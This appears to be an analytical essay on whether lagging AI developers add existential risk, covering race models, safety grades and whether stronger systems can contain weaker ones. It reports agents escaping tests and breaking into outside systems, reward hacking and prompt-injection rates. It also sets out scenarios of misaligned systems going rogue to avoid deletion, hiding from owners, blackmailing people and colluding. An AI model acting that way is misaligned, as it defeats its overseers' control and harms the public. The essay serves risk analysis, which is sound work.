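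Groups with less money usually start from someone else's model. Nous Research, for example, made Hermes 2 Theta by further training Meta's Llama 3 70B. None of the studies measures the lag of an individual who trains a model from scratch. By a rough calculation, a gaming card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second without a break would need about 146 years to train OLMo 2 13B, which is much weaker than models the same person could download in an afternoon.

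## Who takes risks, and why more developers can mean more risk

Premise 2 is that some developers behind the frontier will take risks that the first developers refused. How much danger this adds depends on how many of them do so, why they do it, and whether the first developers are as careful as the premise implies.

### Why a developer goes ahead

Some developers go ahead because they think the danger is small. The leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and at times dismiss them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Other developers may see the danger but care little about it, because strangers would suffer most of the harm. Competition can push even a developer that does care to go ahead, because if a rival will build the system anyway, a developer that holds back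 loses its market and may not make anyone safer. And a few people want to do harm, like those in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

What would restrain a developer depends on why it takes risks. A frightening accident might change the mind of a developer who had underestimated the danger. It would have much less effect on a company that was already frightened but expected its rivals to carry on. That company needs a rule that binds its rivals too. Legal liability could restrain a developer who cares about losing money but not about harming strangers. None of these would stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, and an accident might even show that person how.

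### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose that n developers could build an unsafe system and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a comment under Bergal's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that p might plausibly average about 0.01. At that average, the chance of at least one unsafe system is about 10 per cent with ten developers and 63 per cent with a hundred.

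An unsafe system won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, because others may contain it. If q is the chance that they fail, p becomes pq in the formula. With q = 0.1, the 63 per cent risk falls to about 10 per cent. It stays above 6.3 per cent because several developers may build unsafe systems, and each system has its own chance of escaping control.

| Developers | p = 0.01 | p = 0.01, q = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.1 |
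|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | over 99% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | over 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

Defences that stop nine unsafe systems out of ten therefore lose all their benefit if the number of developers grows tenfold. The value of p also determines which developers the risk comes from. If p is 0.01, the first three developers account for 3 percentage points of risk and the next 97 for another 60. If p is 0.5, the first three account for 88 points and all later developers for the remaining 12.

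Shah was replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that many people would ever be able to build the first AGI. He expected that a couple of people would be able to build it before many others could, that one of them probably would, and that things would then quickly get much better or much worse. He allowed for exceptions, such as a ban on AGI research that works for a while and then fails when the necessary hardware is already widespread.

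Shah's lower figure depends on laws and on a general understanding of the danger. That understanding might come from research, ordinary human caution or warning events, which are serious accidents that humanity could recover from. Kokotajlo replied that he was less optimistic about humanity. He doubted that argument alone could make people so careful, though he thought argument combined with a warning event might. But he didn't expect warnings that were severe enough, because an AGI clever enough to do serious damage would also guess that people would punish it, so it would wait.

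Another commenter had met two people for whom building AGI was an important goal. One said it would be morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing". The commenter admitted that the two were probably unrepresentative, but found a p of one in a hundred hard to believe after meeting them.

### When developers are not independent

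Developers read the same research and live under some of the same laws, so their decisions are correlated. In the extreme case they all make the same choice, and there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them build the unsafe system and a 99 per cent chance that none does, however many developers there are. More realistically, nobody knows how cautious developers will be. If p, the chance that each developer goes ahead, is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of a hundred developers goes ahead falls from 63 to 47 per cent. The bad outcomes are worse, however, because several unsafe systems then tend to appear together. The same is true if many developers adapt one open-weight model, since their systems will share its flaws.

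A law that stops 90 of 100 developers lowers the chance of at least one unsafe system from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, and so does a warning that makes every developer ten times more careful. But warnings probably have the most effect on developers who are already careful. Suppose 99 developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of building an unsafe system and one has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of at least one unsafe system is then 55 per cent. If a warning makes the 99 twice as careful but doesn't change the reckless one, the chance falls only to 52 per cent.

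Nobody knows the number of developers, n, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably far from being able to build AGI, so the survey is a better guide to how many groups want to build it than to how many can.

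### The unilateralist's curse

More developers can mean more risk even if none of them is reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that a group whose members all want what is best for the world will still go ahead with projects too often if any member can act alone. Each member estimates a project's value, and some estimates are too high. Because one member's approval is enough, the most optimistic member in effect decides, and in a larger group that member's estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

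In their model, the project has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error, each person has a 16 per cent chance (p in the earlier formula) of wrongly thinking the project good. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. If V is −2, p is only 2.3 per cent, but with a hundred people the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 90 per cent.

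In the model, better information would also reduce the risk. If good safety tests halved the typical error, a project with a V of −1 would be as easy to recognise as one with a V of −2 is now, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead would fall from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how it worked, and none had revealed it. Staff at the magazine the *Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Whether they were wrong is still open to argument. Thomas Austin was more clearly wrong to release rabbits into the Australian countryside in 1859, which many other people could also have done.

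A person who understands the curse can correct for it by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues similarly that the curse mostly affects people who forget they can be wrong, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational people would escape the curse but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation. Lagging developers have one advantage here, because they can sometimes see that a leader built a system and decided not to release it, but they may attribute that decision to commercial motives and ignore it.

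Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people counter the unilateralist's curse by deferring more to the group or to existing institutions. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, history does not support this advice. That is a good reason not to apply the advice to everything, but the objection is weaker for existential risk, because humanity has survived every unilateral act in the historical record.

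### How rivals make a developer less careful

In the sum, p stays the same however many developers there are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets p depend on the competition. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

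Suppose that no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. By cutting safety slightly, a team improves its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), which gives a chance of disaster of

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If e is only 0.5, the two teams take no risks at all, and the figure for five falls to 60 per cent.

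Knowledge makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams with an e of 1 each learn how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. More teams usually increase the danger too, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. The weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

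In this model, the losing teams never cause a disaster themselves, and they add to the risk only by making the winner hurry. A follower can therefore raise the existential risk without ever finishing a dangerous system, if the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. The reassuring argument leaves out this effect because it covers only the harm that lagging systems do directly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part,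 so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A company can therefore sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as it can.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates this pressure with a model in which the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Any increase in danger therefore comes from changes in the laboratories' behaviour. In his illustrative figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Each laboratory gets the whole benefit of finishing a month earlier but considers only its own share of the added danger. With three laboratories, each will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the three decided together, they would accept the delay for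 a cut of 0.0025.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions Gan used. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. He also assumes that the laboratories are equal. But his formula for who wins the commercial prize gives a laboratory a year behind two evenly matched rivals about a 17 per cent chance, so even a distant follower has some reason to race.

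One of Gan's results supports openness. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, open releases come late and omit much, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. Still, publishing research may raise risk by letting more developers in and lower it by making racing less worthwhile.

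Fear of disaster can also stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would each stop if and only if their rivals did. Because they can't monitor one another perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, where each waits for the others to give up.

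Companies' actions show some sign of this pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to specified dangers. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

### Whether later developers are less careful

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the areas.

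| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three top-ranked companies are also the ones most often at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between them and the rest. xAI is an exception, since it trains at the leaders' scale but gets an F. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so how careful a company is can change within months.

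A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published one. Chinese companies are bound by national AI rules, which the institute summarized for its experts so that they would not judge the companies by Western practices alone. The institute still calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much, though. xAI has one, but its procedures don't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

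The grades partly measure openness. The institute relies mostly on public information and admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that publishes little, so a company could take strong precautions in private and still get a poor grade. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

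Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American agents to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

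CAISI has an interest in results that favour American companies, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. However, the evaluation predates DeepSeek V4, and it is less relevant to determined attackers, who can train away an open-weight model's refusals.

A later comparison covers more companies. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 tests of how models behave as agents, and open-weight models generally did worse, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measured reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on hidden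 malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time, while an open model from the American chipmaker Nvidia had the worst, at 94.3 per cent. So a leading company can do well on one safety test and much worse on another, and weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese companies.

### Break-ins by the leaders' own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, had the most serious known failures of control in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cyber security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.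 One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities at the time, which a more careless developer might not have done. They also published what happened, whereas a company that discloses less could have similar accidents without anyone hearing of them. The incidents therefore don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than DeepSeek or xAI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are stronger, so the same mistake can do more damage. The incidents were recoverable and aren't evidence that people have lost control of frontier AI, but they show that the first half of premise 4, that people control the leading systems, already fails at times, even for the companies that try hardest.

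The break-ins also partly answer Kokotajlo's doubt about warnings, since these agents did visible damage before they were strong enough to get away with it. It is less clear whether such warnings can make a hundred developers as careful as Shah's figure requires.

"Careful leader, careless follower" therefore describes the industry only roughly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more precautions than most of the companies behind them, so premise 2 is true in that sense. But the best grade for existential safety is a D+, xAI combines frontier-scale spending with a failing grade, and the leaders have loosened their promises partly because of the followers. If the leaders' own p is well above one in a hundred, a larger share of the total risk comes from them. The conclusion of the reassuring argument is then easier to accept, although the leaders are a less dependable defence against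 other developers.

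## Whether stronger systems can hold weaker ones in check

According to premise 5, a weaker system can't cause an existential catastrophe in a world that has stronger ones. Whether this is true depends largely on the type of harm. A *fixed-threshold harm* is one that anyone with a certain level of skill can cause, while a *contest harm* requires the attacker to outdo a defender.

### A chess player and an arsonist

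A weak chess player loses almost every game against a strong one because the strong player sees each move and responds to it. The phone program in the earlier example easily beats people, but it beats the best program only about once in a thousand games.

An arsonist also faces a fire brigade that is far better equipped and knows more about fire, but the arsonist needs only some petrol and a moment when nobody is looking. If the fire doubles in size every five minutes, and the brigade can put out a fire up to 64 times as large as the first flames, it has to arrive within half an hour. A brigade ten times as strong would have only about 17 more minutes. A sprinkler that can handle just twice the first flames would also save the building if it came on within five minutes.

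Defenders against someone who wants to cause destruction therefore gain more from acting quickly and protecting targets in advance than from having a stronger AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) describes a typical online argument in which one person warns that AI will help anyone make bioweapons, and another replies, "I can just ask my AI to make a vaccine". A stronger AI might well design the vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread.

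Neither comparison fits a lagging AI system exactly. A real attacker can hide, choose the target, and may need to succeed only once. Even the phone program has a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one of a thousand games. A losing player can also overturn the board, which takes no skill at chess. But an arsonist usually destroys a building, not a city, and an existential catastrophe requires far more destruction. If a disease killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people would be left, and humanity might recover. A fixed-threshold harm becomes existential only if it is extraordinarily destructive, if many such harms add up, or if it removes the people and machines that would have stopped the attacker's next step.

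### The case for containment

The leaders' systems reach each new capability first, so defenders can use them to look for weaknesses before lagging systems can exploit those weaknesses. If a weaker system searches in much the same way as a stronger one, it will mostly find flaws that the stronger one has already found. This is especially likely if the weaker system was distilled from the stronger one. The leaders also have more compute and can run more copies of their systems.

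Defenders may not even need better systems. Paul Christiano (2019) borrows an idea from game theory in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and the extra move never hurts.

Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI, whose goals people don't share, controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the rest. If the AI can grow rich by trading shares or building factories, an aligned AI can do the same for its owners. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people form 99 groups, each as effective as the unaligned AI, by symmetry each group ends up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole keep 99 per cent of the influence.

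The argument rests on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent one that gains them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. Christiano adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, since it can often stop the minority from doing something bad. Here, the minority would be lagging systems with few resources.

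History gives some people confidence that defence will keep up. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a massive shift in favour of attack with predictions that falling oil production would end civilisation. The comparison suggests that people will respond to a growing threat as they do to a shortage, by putting more money and ingenuity into the problem. Attackers also have a reason to invent defences, because rivals tend to copy new weapons.

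These responses take time and only work if people survive the early attacks. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* points out that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but they can't safely do this with a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI system that released a pathogen also wouldn't have to invent a cure to protect itself.

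### Where copying fails

Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

| Exception | Why people may be unable to match the AI | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | If developers can build only AI with alien goals, building a smarter AI doesn't help people | The most important exception |
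| Change of values | Later generations may use their influence for different ends | A lesser worry |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some goals may be more effective than institutions with others | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with a plague or damage the ecosystems they need | A big extra liability for people |
| Persuasion as fragility | An attacker can change what people want instead of killing them | Isolation would help but might cost too much |
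| Unequal persuasion | Simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
| Bargaining | A small group can threaten to destroy everything | Possibly a big problem |
| Recklessness | Those who don't mind destroying the world can use riskier methods | Probably not a big problem |
| Unity | AI systems with explicit goals may form alliances more easily | Probably not a big problem |
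| Simulations | Some of humanity's influence may come through simulated worlds | Strange, but not an obvious failure |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on the present | Probably small, but uncertain |

Human fragility and bargaining matter most for lagging systems, because together they let a weak party gain power by threatening a harm that takes only a fixed level of capability to cause. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of the world's agents share one set of values and 1 per cent share another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The large group can't copy this threat, because it has far more to lose. A lagging system that could release a plague might therefore, by threatening to do so, gain something it could never win in an open contest.

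Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because it seems easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. He says this depends on the technology and that he could easily be wrong. His reason gives little support to premise 5, since people who want to kill everyone can use lagging systems too.

A minority can be stronger than it looks when the majority spends resources on things other than gaining influence. If the unaligned AI puts its whole 1 per cent into gaining influence and people put in a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI supplies about 9 per cent of all the resources used for that purpose. Christiano notes that the majority could reduce this advantage, for example by taxing those who save.

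Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI system that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes. People may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an unaligned system could exploit that. Christiano replied that a user could give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the user in control of it, and leave the details to the AI. This answers much of the objection, but only for users willing to trust a very capable system with their money, computers and perhaps weapons.

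### Defenders who hold back

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. One reason he gives is that attack is easier than defence in many fields, because an attacker can concentrate on one poorly protected target while the defender has to protect them all.

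Optimists reply that both sides have roughly the same actions available and that AI can multiply a defender's resources as quickly as an attacker's. This is a good reply for a race to build factories or buy computers, but it works less well where attack and defence are different tasks. Finding one flaw in an operating system, for example, is very different from proving that it has none. Engineers have come close to such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, and ruled out large classes of attack. AI could make these proofs much easier to produce, but nobody can verify the human immune system in the same way.

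Byrnes also expects people not to trust their good AGIs enough. A defending system might request control of a power grid because it has detected an attack that no human can see. Its operators would have to consider whether it was mistaken or was itself the threat. Refusing would often be sensible, since even the leading companies sometimes lose control of their agents, but having to wait for permission slows the defence.

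Byrnes also gives limited resources as a reason, and stresses the need to prevent bad AGIs from arising. A government that forbids its AI to interfere with other developers can act only after a dangerous system exists. Byrnes doubts that better cyber security, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He sees only extreme options, such as forcibly preventing all AGI, building a huge defence system after an AGI disaster, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off. He thinks responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively, and that an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

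The law also restricts defenders. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) point out that whoever operates a defending AI is liable for what it does, while an attacking AI can steal money, break into servers and blackmail people. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but may have few rights to act beyond them. Police can act only within their own country and after somebody breaks a law, so they couldn't stop a system that gained power by legal persuasion. Armies and secret services can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war.

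The owner of a dangerous system may also refuse to let anyone shut it down, because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over. Governments could give defending systems wider powers, but Barten and Martin warn that those powers could threaten citizens too. Defenders have lawful advantages in money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, but these are much greater against a small criminal group than against a lagging system that a foreign government protects.

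In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd wrote that such defences might work against AGI but not against a system that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. He expects the defences to provide months to years of extra safety. His objection is weaker if the defenders have superhuman systems and the attackers don't, as in premise 5.

### What happens when both sides invest more

A common way to measure the balance between attack and defence is to compare costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this ratio may change with the amounts spent, so the attacker might need more or less than $6 million to defeat a defender who spends $2 million.

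A wall across half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go round it. In the Second World War, Germany went round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Their models of invasions and software attacks show a similar pattern, which they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. At low levels of investment, more spending on both sides helps the attacker find gaps in the defense, but at high levels the defender covers nearly all of them.

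A simplified calculation shows how this affects a stronger defender. Suppose a program has N equally obscure flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender independently finds and repairs each before the attack with probability d. The attacker can then expect to have

N · a · (1 − d)

usable flaws. If the defender searches k times as hard as the attacker, it misses each flaw with probability (1 − a)^k. The table uses N = 100.

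| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws, defender works ten times as hard | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the attacker and defender search equally hard, the attacker does best when each finds half the flaws, but still has a good chance of finding a usable flaw when each finds 99 per cent. A tenfold advantage for the defender makes little difference when both sides search very little, but almost decides the outcome when both search hard. So if AI makes searching much easier for everyone, the stronger side's advantage should become more useful.

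This assumes the defender repairs every flaw it finds. A hospital that never updates its equipment stays vulnerable no matter how many flaws the best AI discovers. More investment also doesn't favour defence in every field. Garfinkel and Dafoe think their conditions may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence. The Course Correct makes the broader point that there is no single balance between attack and defence.

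Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. If four independent layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks, fewer than 2 in 1,000 get through. But layers help only if the attacker has to pass all of them. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one field and victory there is enough for a takeover. For example, excellent cyber security cannot stop a pathogen that someone has already released.

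### Vulnerabilities that superior strength doesn't remove

In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, technology makes destruction so easy that somebody in a large population will cause it. His "easy nukes" scenario is one example. A more damaging attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

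This is the most direct challenge to premise 5. A stronger AI system could help only by preventing the pathogen's release or protecting enough people afterwards. Bostrom thinks a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing, which could mean constant surveillance of everyone. A frontier AI system might make such surveillance possible, but governments would have to accept it before the pathogen existed.

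In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could hide its nuclear submarines or detect a missile launch. The side that struck first could have expected to survive relatively unscathed, at least if its planners ignored nuclear winter. Lagging developers could face a similar incentive. A rival's growing strength could provoke a government to attack the rival's data centres, or to use a dangerous system of its own, before the rival's lead became permanent.

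A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gas emissions. A leader able to defeat any one of a million lagging systems might still fail to prevent the combined effects of their ordinary use. This resembles the earlier worry about a competitive ecosystem of AI agents.

The remaining category, Type-0, covers hidden dangers in a discovery. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had misunderstood how one ingredient would behave. This kind of disaster normally happens to whoever tries the technology first, so it adds to the risk from frontier developers. A lagging developer would add to the risk mainly by trying something the leaders had declined to try.

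Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't by itself refute premise 5, because devastation as he defines it need not be existential. But his examples show that having stronger systems is not enough to hold weaker ones in check.

### Why a system that expects to lose might still act

Barten and Martin give three reasons why the likelihood of defeat might not deter a lagging system that wants power. A system that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain failure. It may have a limited goal that doesn't require taking over the world. Or it may misjudge its chances.

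A system that values only eventually achieving its goal should act now if acting now is more likely to achieve it than waiting. Even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking if waiting offers a lower one. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us".

Kokotajlo expected a clever AGI to wait until it was strong enough, but a lagging system has less reason to wait. If the frontier is pulling away, the lagging system's chances of success fall every month. If Premise 3 holds, such a system can therefore be more likely to attack early, though less likely to succeed. Developers could reduce this pressure by promising to store old models instead of deleting them, if the models believed the promise and cared about survival for its own sake.

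An early attack would usually be easier to survive, and it could serve as a warning. Barten and Martin imagine a system using hacking, blackmail and attempts to have someone make known pathogens to create enough chaos that it can survive and gather resources. Defeating the system wouldn't undo all of that damage. If it had persuaded someone to release a pathogen, the disease would keep spreading even if defenders switched the system off a week later.

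Barten and Martin call their assessments of individual fields speculative, and Barten says they wrote about half of the post with help from AI. Their reasons why a system might attempt a long-shot attack are logically sound, but we can't infer from them how often real systems will think this way. People who use AI for mass murder are easier to predict in this respect, since they may not care about losing.

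### Whether the weaker system could find a stronger ally

Some of the stronger systems might cooperate with the weaker one, whereas Premise 5 treats them as its opponents. A frontier system with hidden goals could have little freedom to act because its developer watches it closely. A lagging system run by a careless owner could be free to rent servers, move money and recruit people, while the stronger one supplied plans or ignored an attack that it was supposed to detect.

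Such an alliance would have problems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that negotiated deals work only when neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. He is writing about people bargaining with a superintelligence, but the point applies equally to a weak AI bargaining with a strong one. The strong system could promise a share of the future and later take it back. The weak one might accept anyway if it expected its owner to shut it down. It might also not realize that the strong system was using it.

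The danger from an alliance depends on how likely the leading developers are to have a misaligned system without knowing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that this chance is 10 per cent, and that such a system would take over 20 per cent of the time alone and 30 per cent of the time with help from a lagging system. That help would raise the total risk from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. Most of the risk would still come from the frontier, but the lagging system would increase it by half without being dangerous on its own. Barten and Martin therefore want developers to limit communication between AI systems or find ways to make them resist collusion.

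### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The compute used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1. They might then earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

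These copies would have no bodies, and people could try to switch off their servers. Karnofsky replies that the copies could recruit human allies, hide their activities from the company that owned the servers, or set up protected sites of their own. A site with enough weapons might deter an attack, as many small countries do.

By the same calculation, the leaders have the advantage if their systems remain loyal. A lagging developer with 1 per cent of the frontier's compute could run about 3 million copies against the frontier's 300 million, if each copy needs the same amount of compute. If human-level systems are dangerous because of their numbers, a hundred times as many loyal systems should be a powerful defence against an attempt to seize control.

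But companies will want most of the leaders' copies to write software or serve customers. If only 1 per cent of the 300 million work on defence, there will be no more defenders than the 3 million attackers. The attackers could also multiply by stealing compute. If their numbers doubled every month and nobody responded, 3 million copies would become 300 million in less than seven months. Securing servers well would slow this growth, as would using them to run other AI systems productively. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems and plenty of spare computers could be especially risky because a single escaped system would have little competition for those computers.

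Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments would not necessarily help. If AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate, he writes in Cold Takes, the balance that mattered would be between AI systems and people. The leaders' 300 million copies would then add to the AI systems' power over people. Copies of one model could share the same hidden flaw, so many might turn against people together, though perhaps not all, since many of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

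Having more defenders matters much less for a fixed-threshold harm. Three hundred million defenders can search for suspicious purchases and design treatments, but one attacker may be enough to help somebody release a pathogen. Extra copies help only if they can get the right information and people act on what they find.

### When premise 5 is true

Premise 5 is most plausible for a lagging system that tries to seize permanent control of the world by itself. It would have to acquire computers, money and weapons while others resisted, and then keep them. Stronger systems could stop it if people had already put enough of them to work on defence, given them the necessary powers, and fixed the weaknesses these systems found. The stronger systems would also have to have no hidden goals that might lead them to side with the attacker.

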